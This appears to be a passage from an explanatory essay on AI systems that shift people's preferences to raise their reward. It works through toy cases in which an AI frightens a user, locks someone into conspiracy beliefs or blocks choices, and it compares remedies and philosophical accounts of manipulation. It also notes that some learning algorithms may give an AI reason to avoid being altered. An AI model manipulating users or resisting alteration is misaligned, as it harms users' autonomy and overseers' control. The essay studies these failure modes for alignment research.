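A direct test would record what real people want, train an AI over a long horizon to serve those preferences, and then measure the same people's preferences again. None of the robot, recommender or user-feedback experiments above did this. Carroll and colleagues' recommender study came close in simulation, but initial preferences made up only part of its objective. *PRISM-X* combines personalised fine-tuning with real users, but the effects described above are in how people wrote to the models, and people can become more agreeable in conversation without wanting anything new.

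Besides measuring preferences twice, a test would need a comparison group whose AI does nothing, to match the inaction policy. To tell whether an AI changes preferences as a means to its goal or as a side effect, the test would also need a second AI, trained on the same preferences as if they could never change.

How people are asked about their preferences can change their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where it lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. A viewer might prefer the clip in which the vehicle collects more points, or the one in which it makes better decisions. Without changing the game's rewards, the researchers shifted people's choices by showing them extra calculations, by training them to judge in a particular way and, in some cases, just by rewording the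 question.

Researchers studying changing desires could mistake such an effect for a new preference, particularly if the AI had taught people a different way to judge its work. Asking the comparison group the same questions would reveal any effect of the questions alone. To separate a new way of judging from a new desire, researchers could also observe what people choose when the AI is absent, and check again some weeks later.

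## When the influence is help and when it is manipulation

Even if an experiment showed that an AI had changed what someone wanted, it would not show whether the AI had wronged them. People change one another's desires all the time and are often thanked for it. An AI that serves a person's original preferences has a stronger defence than most who do this, because it acts for the sake of something the person wanted.

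Carroll and colleagues' second story about Charlie is a good test case. He wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. His AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but worries constantly. Under his original preferences, the old routine scores −1 and the new one scores 0, but under his new preferences the new routine scores −5.

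### The case for calling it help

People hire personal trainers partly so that they will want to exercise. Someone who is afraid of flying pays a therapist to remove the fear, and someone giving up alcohol may ask a friend to talk them out of drinking whenever they waver. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that institutions also shape preferences deliberately. Schools try to teach children to value fairness and tolerance, and public health programmes treat a liking for cigarettes as something to change, since addiction and misinformation helped produce it. Kanwal and Tran want alignment research to govern how AI systems influence preferences, and would accept influence that people endorse on reflection, within limits that guard against manipulation. That leaves the question of what counts as manipulation.

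Parfit describes a man who asks his wife to protect his present values from his later ones. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". Years later he has inherited the land and lost his ideals. He asks her to consent and says he releases her from the promise. She refuses because, in her view, the man who could release her no longer exists.

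The wife is as loyal to her husband's earlier preferences as an AI that maximises initial reward, and Alice asked her assistant for something similar in January. But the wife only withholds her consent. She doesn't try to change her husband's preferences, and he remains free to argue with her. An AI serving the young nobleman could have reason to keep him a socialist so that he never asked for that consent. The nobleman also chose the means himself, whereas Charlie never asked anyone to frighten him.

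### Why it may still wrong the person

Wanting an outcome doesn't mean agreeing to every way of bringing it about. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking wrongs the patient, even if the patient wanted to be cured and the operation works. A reward function can record someone's objection to a method only as a number, which a large enough gain will outweigh. That is how Alice's AI came to frighten her. Consent is supposed to work differently, so the surgeon can't make up for a patient's refusal by showing that the benefits would be large.

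Charlie's original preferences also don't cover most of what the AI does to him. His new routine scores a perfect 0 on them because he drinks the amount he used to aim for. Only the later Charlie's ratings reflect the dread, and the AI ignores those ratings. If someone had described the whole arrangement to him beforehand, he might well have turned it down.

The chapter *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that looking after oneself is a moral duty to one's future self. On this view, people must not damage the conditions their future selves will need to act on any principles at all, and they are responsible for the predictable effects of their choices on those selves. A future self also has a right to an "open present", in which it can pursue its own principles. If Charlie owes this much to the man he will become, an assistant acting on his behalf should not have more freedom to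 affect that man than Charlie does.

This claim has limits, since people bind their later selves whenever they take out a mortgage or make a promise. But it still weakens the analogy with the nobleman. Even if his wife is right to refuse him, the older man loses something, and a score based only on his youthful ideals would leave out that loss.

### Asking the person afterwards

Governments face a similar question when they "nudge" people, which means changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. A cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first, for example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

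In the version of this test in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), we imagine the person after the nudge with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. We ask whether they are glad of the choice they made, and whether they are glad that someone nudged them. The second question protects people who would rather make their own mistakes.

The test works for nudges that help people reach goals they already have. The cafeteria menu, for example, doesn't change a diner's wish for a long life. Charlie's AI also serves a goal he had, but it does so by replacing that goal with another.

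By his new standards, two units of water are better than one, so the later Charlie has reason to be glad of the change. Whether the idealised Charlie would agree depends on his anxiety. If it is an irrational habit of thought, the idealisation removes it, and he may resent the time he lost to it. If it is a reasonable response to the danger, it stays and he approves. Applying the test therefore requires deciding which fears are reasonable. Pettigrew finds the same difficulty with pensions. Whether to nudge someone into paying in £200 a month instead of £140 depends on whether it is irrational to care less about one's retired self, and experts disagree about that. Pettigrew would nearly always go by the nudged person's own view of what is rational, but influence can change that view too.

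The more serious objection, from the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself, is that some choices change people's values in ways that lead them to approve of the choice. Pettigrew's example is a person who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges them into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test even though it pushed them towards a life they didn't want. Bob, once converted, would approve of his conversion in the same way. Paul and Sunstein later concluded, in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think comparing people's welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives can be compared.

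### Asking both before and after

Requiring approval under both the original and the new preferences rules out converting Bob, since natural Bob rates it at −100, but it doesn't rule out frightening Charlie. His original preferences favour the new routine by 0 to −1, and his new ones also favour two units over one. The plan even satisfies a stricter rule that Carroll and colleagues consider, under which no self the AI could produce may prefer inaction. They mark the result as hard to assess.

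Pettigrew rejects the simple repair because of a case much like Charlie's. A childless person rates becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If they become a parent, they will rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, yet they would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

His own test replaces a person's ratings at one moment with a weighted average. For each possible future, the person takes the rating that each of their selves in that future would give it, and weights these ratings by how much each self should count. Suppose the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter. Parenthood then scores

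¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

and staying childless scores 120, because the person's values would not change. A nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after, so this one fails.

With the same weights, Charlie's anxious future scores ¾ × 0 + ¼ × (−5) = −1.25, compared with −1 if the AI leaves him alone. That future narrowly fails too, but it would pass the first half of the test if he gave his later self less than a fifth of the weight. Like the real-time objective, this calculation relies on the two Charlies rating their lives on the same scale.

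An influence can pass Pettigrew's weighted test by making the later self enthusiastic enough, and this weakness matters more for an AI than for a cafeteria. The happily childless person might rate that life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but rate parenthood at 128 once they were a parent. The weighted score for parenthood is then 38, so the test permits the nudge to adopt because the later self's enthusiasm outweighs the present self's reluctance. With the same weights, Bob's conversion fails, scoring −50 against 10 for inaction, but it would pass if the converted Bob rated conspiracy theories above 340 instead of at 100. An AI that had to pass this test before influencing anyone would therefore have reason to make people extremely enthusiastic about whatever it led them to prefer.

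Pettigrew's rules for setting the weights offer some protection. People may give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to one who seems alien to them. Natural Bob could use either rule against the conspiracy theorist.

Many people have never thought about such weights, however. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it, both before and after the nudge. He objects to letting a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, decide what those people want. He does not claim that influence without such evidence must violate autonomy, since people may endorse their new ends on reflection, and many liberals think that is enough. A company whose assistant advises millions of people every day arguably has great power over their lives.

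### How the change came about

Approval tests are based on what people think of a change, while another approach looks at the process that produced it. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, someone who suspects they are missing something in jazz and keeps going to concerts until they love it has changed legitimately, while someone whom a cult has drilled into loving jazz has not.

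Charlie's treatment does badly by this standard. He didn't ask for it, and the more anxious he becomes about dehydration, the harder he will find it to decide that he has worried enough. If he had asked for reminders that he could switch off, he could have directed the change himself. The robot that blocks a player's way to the onions also does badly, because it prevents a change the player would have made freely. Approval tests can easily miss this, since a player who never discovers that they like onions has no reason to object.

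Self-direction comes in degrees, and much ordinary influence falls in the middle. A recommender system might fill someone's feed with jazz until they love it, without forcing them to watch or asking what they would like to become. Philosophical accounts of manipulation help with such cases because they cover the method of influence in more detail.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Honest argument does that too, so a definition has to distinguish the two. Philosophers have suggested that manipulation is hidden, that it subverts autonomy or that it bypasses reason, but according to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, all three suggestions face crippling counterexamples. For instance, a politician who quotes scripture so that religious voters will think he is one of them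 doesn't bypass their reason, because he relies on them to draw that inference. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden either, since Charlie could know exactly what his AI was doing and still be frightened.

The most influential account, which Klenk traces to earlier work by Noggle, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks violates the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. This account separates giving Charlie reasons from exploiting his anxiety. If the AI tells him truthfully what too little water does to the body, he may become worried, but only as worried as the facts warrant. If it inflates his fear to make him drink more, it is tricking him. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists almost exactly this method as a manipulative tactic: drawing someone's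 attention to something they fear about an option, then heightening the fear until they change their mind.

The AI's plan has another sign of trickery. It convinces Charlie that he should drink three units a day, but it sets that target only because he will miss it and drink two.

Klenk argues that the trickery account nevertheless fails in the cases that matter most. It does fit AI systems awkwardly, because it depends on what the manipulator thinks. An AI trained to maximise a score may have no view about how afraid Charlie should be, so on a strict reading it could never manipulate him. We can avoid this problem by asking how much fear the danger warrants, regardless of the AI's view. An AI could still manipulate Charlie using only true statements. If it described every danger of dehydration but left out that two units are plenty, he would end up far too worried.

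### The personal trainer

Whether influence is help or manipulation depends on facts about truth, method and consent, and a reward function may contain little of this information. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she is energised, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

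| Diana's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 10 | −100 |
| Energised | −100 | 100 |

These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, and the AI's actions move Diana between her two states exactly as they move Bob between his. Only the labels differ, yet many people would say the trainer should get Diana off the couch and the recommender should leave Bob alone.

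Suppose it is right to influence Diana and wrong to influence Bob. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that starts at random in one of the two situations. If its objective depends only on the mathematical structure, which both situations share, it must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Under the initial-reward objective, the AI leaves Bob in his natural state and tired Diana on the couch. Under the real-time objective, it influences both over a long enough horizon. They conclude that even if there is a single right way to act, the structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it.

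The approval tests have the same limitation when we apply them to these ratings:

| Test | Charlie made anxious | Bob converted | Diana nudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval before and afterwards | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on the later self | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No row in the table distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. Pettigrew's test could distinguish them if Diana gave her energised self more than 55% of the weight and Bob gave his conspiracy-theorist self none, but the difference would then come from the weights, which are not part of the reward function.

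The argument assumes that the right answers differ, but Carroll and colleagues are not sure they do. They consider leaving Diana on the couch roughly acceptable and nudging her hard to judge, because she may have every right not to be bothered. Anyone who shares that doubt can instead consider a person too depressed to want the treatment that would restore their interest in life.

A critic can reply that the two cases look alike only because the models leave out what matters morally. A workout gives Diana energy, while the videos give Bob false beliefs. Diana may also have installed the trainer for this very purpose, and may be able to silence it whenever she likes. If the models included these facts, they would no longer match. The critic can also question the identical ratings, since it is hard to believe that being told to exercise is as bad for Diana as becoming a conspiracy theorist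 is for Bob.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but answer that real descriptions will be incomplete too, because getting people to express everything morally relevant as a reward is very hard. Identical ratings are also less of a coincidence than they seem if different people's numbers share no common scale, since each person may use −100 to express strong dislike.

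The reply succeeds against the broadest version of the claim. Designers could build a richer model that records whether the AI told the truth, whether the person asked for the change and whether they could stop it. But the designers would already need a view about what makes influence legitimate to choose those facts, and they could not have learned that view from ratings like Bob's and Diana's. They could also write a separate objective for each of two simple cases. But a social media feed may push its users towards new hobbies, holiday destinations and political parties at once, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could write by hand a single objective that handles every such case acceptably.

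## Design changes meant to remove the motive

Designers who can't say which kinds of influence are legitimate might still build an AI that has nothing to gain from influencing anyone. Farquhar and colleagues prefer this approach. They argue that there may be no defensible ranking of people's political views, and that building one into an AI might be unethical even if it existed. Researchers have proposed removing the gain by changing the AI's score, its predictions, how far ahead it looks or what it is allowed to do.

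### Charging for manipulation

Alice's January preferences already give −6 to an evening of being frightened. A designer who thinks this is too little could raise the charge to P. Over H evenings, frightening her on the first one then scores 9(H − 1) − P, compared with 4H for leaving her alone, so influence pays when

H > (9 + P) / 5

A penalty of 6 deters the AI for up to three evenings, a penalty of 100 for 21 evenings, and a penalty of 1,000 for 201 evenings, or less than seven months. Any finite penalty will fail to deter an assistant that plans far enough ahead.

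A penalty larger than anything the AI could gain would protect Alice, but it would also make the AI very timid. Over a year, the AI gains at most 5 × 365 − 9 = 1,816 points before the penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed that. If a passing remark about salt had a 1% chance of frightening her, the AI would lose about 18 points on average by making it, more than four ordinary evenings are worth. The AI would avoid mentioning her health at all. The penalty also doesn't cover any method that Alice didn't think to dislike in January.

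Penalizing the AI for changing Alice's desires, whatever method it uses, would work better. Each evening after the change brings the AI 5 extra points, so a penalty of more than 5 points for each of those evenings would outweigh the gain however far ahead the AI plans. But the standard reward function can't include this penalty, because it has no term for what she later wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. Alice could then express a preference about her own preferences, such as wanting to care about her health but not because someone has scared her.

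Designers could penalize an AI for changing a person's desires. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward function can express such a penalty, or any other objective for a DR-MDP, if the state includes the whole history of events. Deciding which changes to penalize is harder. If the reward function penalizes every change in desire, the AI gains by preventing changes that people would have made by themselves. The robot in Overcooked would have even more reason to keep the player away from the onions. To penalize only the changes that the AI causes, designers must know how the person would have changed without it.

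### Planning as if desires could not be moved

An AI will not frighten Alice for the sake of her later cooking if its plans assume that nothing it does can affect her desires. Farquhar and colleagues develop this idea into what they call a path-specific objective. It works in three steps:

1. The designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing.
2. They estimate how the person's desires would develop after that action.
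3. The AI scores each action it could take as if the desires will develop in that way regardless, while the rest of the world responds normally.

The AI chooses the action a with the highest expected U(a, Z_d), where d is the default action and Z_d is the course the person's desires would take after d.

In their illustration, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for the short path, but a person is blocking the short path. The AI can push them into a river, and an ordinary AI does. With a path-specific objective that protects the person's position, the AI calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption pushing achieves nothing, so the AI takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

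Alice gets the same protection. The AI calculates as if she will cook four times in ten whatever it tells her, so frightening her loses 10 points on the first evening and gains nothing later, however long the horizon. The robot in Overcooked has no reason to block the onions, because it calculates as if the player will keep preferring plates. Charlie is less protected. If his aim stays at two units, he drinks one whatever the AI does, and his original preferences give no weight to the dread. Frightening him then scores the same as leaving him alone, so the AI has no reason to prefer either.

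Designers usually can't measure Z_d exactly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating it by simulating a trustworthy policy, assuming a simple rule for how desires drift, or holding desires at their present value. A poor estimate makes the AI's plans worse but does not bring the motive back, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the AI does. In their simulated recommender system, all three methods slowed the change in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the simulated trustworthy policy slowing it slightly more. Each method added less than 15% to the training time.

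Side effects remain because the method removes the link between the AI's actions and people's desires only from the AI's calculations, not from the world. Bob's lock-in continues because it never depended on the AI gaining from his beliefs. The AI also has no reason to avoid a harmful change that it can't take into account. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content that interests them most. A recommender with a path-specific objective would show them that content even though it gains nothing from the radicalisation.

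They recommend the method only where accidental influence does little harm. They also accept that the AI will score lower on its original reward function, since that function never covered everything people care about.

The protection removes helpful influence as well as harmful influence. Suppose someone asks a therapy chatbot to cure their fear of flying so that they can visit their family. They can visit only if the fear changes, so a chatbot that plans as if the fear can't change has no reason to treat it. The designers could exempt this fear from the protection, but then they would still be deciding which influence is legitimate.

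Some AI systems may ignore changes to their objectives merely because of how they learn. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses, one of them by Langlois and Everitt, which suggest that this differs between two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Both estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s, by moving the estimate towards a target:

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a)

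Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the AI takes there. The second formula instead uses the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose someone alters the AI, and it later acts badly by its old standard. SARSA's estimates include those bad actions, so the AI may learn to avoid being altered. Q-learning's estimates are calculated as if the best action will follow, so they give the AI no reason to avoid being altered.

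This difference does not help Alice, because it concerns the AI's later actions, not hers. Both algorithms would learn from experience that Alice eats better when she is frightened.

### Using the preferences a person would have had anyway

Scoring by θ₀ also treats a person's views in January as final. Carroll and colleagues consider an alternative that scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing:

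U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

The second sum runs over the cognitive states the person might have been in at step t if the AI had not acted, weighted by their probabilities. If Bob starts as a believer, he would return to his natural state after one step without the AI, so only the first step uses the believer's ratings. The AI shows him conspiracies once and then stops, which ends the lock-in.

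Judging outcomes by natural preferences instead of initial ones doesn't help Charlie. Left alone, he would keep aiming for two units a day, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, and the best policy still makes him anxious. Under this objective, the AI can still affect the outcome by changing what the person wants.

Uninfluenceable learning has a similar limit. In this family of methods, an AI learns its reward function as it works, but its actions can't shift what it should expect to learn. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions. In direct learning, the AI treats the reward function its user intends as a fixed unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the counterfactual version, the AI works out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function.

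In both versions, the AI's only remaining reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues note that an AI might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more. The result also holds only if the feedback is private. Alice's isn't, because her choice of dinner is both evidence about her preferences and what she eats, so the AI can still gain by changing it.

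A stricter proposal from Carroll and colleagues rules this out. The AI maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the probability of every sequence of cognitive states exactly as it would be under inaction. It may not frighten Alice, make Charlie anxious or keep Bob a believer. In most of the paper's examples, the only permitted policy is inaction. The constraint would even stop the robot in Overcooked from fetching onions, because that help changes how the player's tastes develop. Replacing the constraint with a penalty for departures, as in the earlier recommender study, allows more help but also lets the AI influence people again when the reward outweighs the penalty.

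This approach depends on what counts as inaction. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is even harder to define for an assistant that someone has relied on for years, since switching it off would change them too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor.

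They also warn that a baseline of no intervention works badly for some people, such as those whose preferences are already being shaped by addiction. Even the natural evolution of Alice's preferences includes the influence of years of fast-food advertising, and an AI bound to preserve that evolution could do nothing to counter the adverts. Defenders can answer that nobody has found a reliable way to tell an AI which departures are improvements. Doing too little may be safer than doing too much where the influence could be serious.

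### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that allows influence when all of a person's possible selves agree to it. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of the policy π when a single cognitive state, θ, judges every step. A cognitive state is reachable if some policy could lead the person into it. Several policies may pass, so the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher under one cognitive state and at least as high under all the others. The full objective, called ParetoUD, never weighs a gain under one state against a loss under another, so the scores from different states don't have to share a scale.

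In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either career. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either choice. It doesn't allow the AI to convert Bob or nudge Diana, because in each case one self prefers inaction.

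However, ParetoUD does allow the AI to make Charlie anxious. Carroll and colleagues list this as the best policy under ParetoUD because of how each self rates the outcomes. The Charlie who aims for three units rates drinking two at −5. If he still subtracts a point for each missing unit, as he did originally, he rates drinking one at −6. His dread lowers both ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which he prefers. The test compares drinking two units with drinking one when Charlie is already anxious, but never compares being anxious with being calm.

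Scaring Alice may pass for the same reason. Over ten evenings her initial preferences favour it by 75 to 40, and an Alice who is disgusted by fast food would presumably favour it too. It fails only if the AI could also produce an Alice who objects, perhaps one who no longer cares about her health. Such an Alice has a veto even if the AI would never choose to produce her. An AI that could change people in more ways would therefore face more vetoes, and might be allowed to do less.

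Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always passes. They also claim that inaction leaves a person's preferences unchanged, but this isn't generally true in a DR-MDP, where preferences can also change on their own. Carroll and colleagues agree that the objective is very cautious, but reply that if an AI can't improve on inaction for every self, its designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build it. This is a good answer for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but a weaker one for Diana's trainer. It also doesn't address Charlie's case, in which ParetoUD allows too much.

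### Looking less far ahead, or planning again

The AI has reason to frighten Alice only if it takes at least four evenings into account. With a shorter horizon it would not frighten her, but it would also be a poor guide to her health, which depends on what she does over months.

According to Carroll and colleagues, shortening the horizon puts slow forms of influence out of the AI's reach and leaves it less time to recover any reward it gives up to influence the person. But a shorter horizon also keeps the AI from accounting for later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but makes users distrust the site later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. No horizon length is safe in general. In one of the paper's constructed cases, scored by real-time reward, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it is best exactly when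 the number of steps is odd.

Lengthening an AI's planning horizon does not prevent clickbait if the AI scores every step by the user's initial preferences. A user who has not yet been disappointed by clickbait rates it above ordinary news, and the AI keeps using that rating even after the user becomes disillusioned.

An AI that looks only one step ahead still has reason to show Bob conspiracies if he starts as a believer, because doing so earns an immediate reward. Charlie's extra drinking happens after that one step, so the AI doesn't count it and is again indifferent between frightening him and leaving him alone.

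Designers could instead let the AI plan far ahead but replan at every step using the person's latest preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that this is essentially the algorithm Everitt and colleagues proposed for an AI that ignores later changes to its objective.

Having the AI plan again helps when people come to regret what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would be unhappy as one. An AI that serves his initial ambition gets him to write and never lets him stop, even though he rates each step of his new life at −10. An AI that plans again also gets him to write, but stops encouraging him once he dislikes it. Similarly, an AI that plans again stops showing clickbait to users once they are disillusioned.

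Planning again doesn't prevent the first push, and it doesn't help people who come to approve of what happened to them. Alice's AI still frightens her if it looks at least four evenings ahead, and Bob still gets conspiracy theories once he believes in them. Carroll and colleagues find that Charlie also becomes anxious whenever the AI looks more than one step ahead. Planning again might even make his case worse. Their results list making Charlie aim for four units as the best policy by the preferences he has when he aims for three, so an AI that served each new set of preferences in turn could keep raising his anxiety.

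The AI must also not anticipate its own change of plan. If it did, it would have reason to stop Alice from changing her mind, just as the rock-gathering AI had reason to avoid its user.

### Rules about how an AI may influence people

Developers can also restrict an AI's methods, whatever it stands to gain. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the two companies want their models to behave, both include rules against manipulating people. An AI that treats such a rule as a strict constraint makes no exceptions, however large the gain.

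A rule that let an assistant change people's minds only by giving them accurate and relevant information would not remove its motive for changing them. The assistant could not tell Charlie that he needs three units of water when two are enough. But it could still give Alice a true account of what fast food does to her arteries, and she might hate that evening just as much. It would use whichever permitted method changed her most, including choosing which truths to tell her and when. The rule would also not cover the robot in Overcooked, which blocks the player without communicating anything.

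Besides writing a rule down, developers have to train the model to follow it, and training that rewards influence can work against the rule.

Kanwal and Tran want to govern how people's preferences develop, as well as the methods an AI uses. In their proposal, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

- It may cause only so much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, long-term commitments and values.
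- The person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events.
- It may shift the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It must not add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- The less certain it is of what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

The limit on factual errors lets the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob, a distinction that reward functions alone could not make. It also protects Charlie, provided the model includes his false belief that he needs three units. But the limit only forbids making errors worse, so if Bob already believes the theories, the AI could keep him just as mistaken.

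The limit on shifting preferences would count that as influence, since Bob would have recovered without the AI. Kanwal and Tran measure the shift at each step as

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | AI's policy], E[θₜ | baseline policy])

where E is an average over possible outcomes and d is a measure of distance. They cap both Δₜ and its total over time. Averages can hide a great deal, however. A policy that left Charlie aiming for one unit or three, with equal probability, would keep his average aim at two, so Δₜ would be zero. Comparing the whole distribution of outcomes would fix this. An AI that gains from influence would still have reason to use up its whole allowance, in whatever way raised its score the most.

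Two of the other limits give little protection against an AI with a fixed score. One relies on uncertainty to make the AI keep Alice's options open, but an AI that treats θ₀ as certain has no such uncertainty. The other relies on Alice's judgment when she looks back at the end. By then the AI has changed her, so it could meet this limit by making her content.

Kanwal and Tran leave others to settle the size of each allowance, the measure of distance and the baseline, and say that these choices involve moral judgements. They argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool with brief, limited effects could follow simpler rules. Carroll and colleagues give some reason to think that imperfect rules can work, observing that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

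### The same three people under each remedy

This table shows how the remedies apply to three of the earlier cases, assuming that Alice's desires would have stayed the same without the AI and that the last rule is strictly followed.

| Remedy | Does Bob, who starts as a believer, stay one? | Does the AI frighten Alice, over ten evenings? | Does the AI make Charlie anxious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial reward) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
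| Charge of 100 for frightening Alice | Yes | No, but it would over 22 | Yes |
| Path-specific objective | Yes, as a side effect | No | Indifferent |
| Scoring by natural preferences | For one more step | Yes | Yes |
| No departure from natural evolution | No | No | No |
| ParetoUD | No | Yes, unless another reachable self objects | Yes |
| One-step horizon | Yes | No | Indifferent |
| Planning again, ten steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
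| Accurate information only | No | Only with true warnings | No |

Forbidding every departure from natural evolution is the only single remedy that protects Alice, Bob and Charlie, but it forbids almost everything the AI could do. Designers could also protect all three by combining a path-specific objective with the rule about accurate information. The rule would keep the AI from giving Bob conspiracy theories or exaggerating the danger to Charlie, and the objective would remove its reason to frighten Alice with true warnings.

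The combination would still let a recommender narrow people's interests by showing them accurate articles on topics they already like. A chatbot designed this way would also be a poor therapist, because it could tell a nervous flyer how safe flying is but would have no incentive to reduce the fear.
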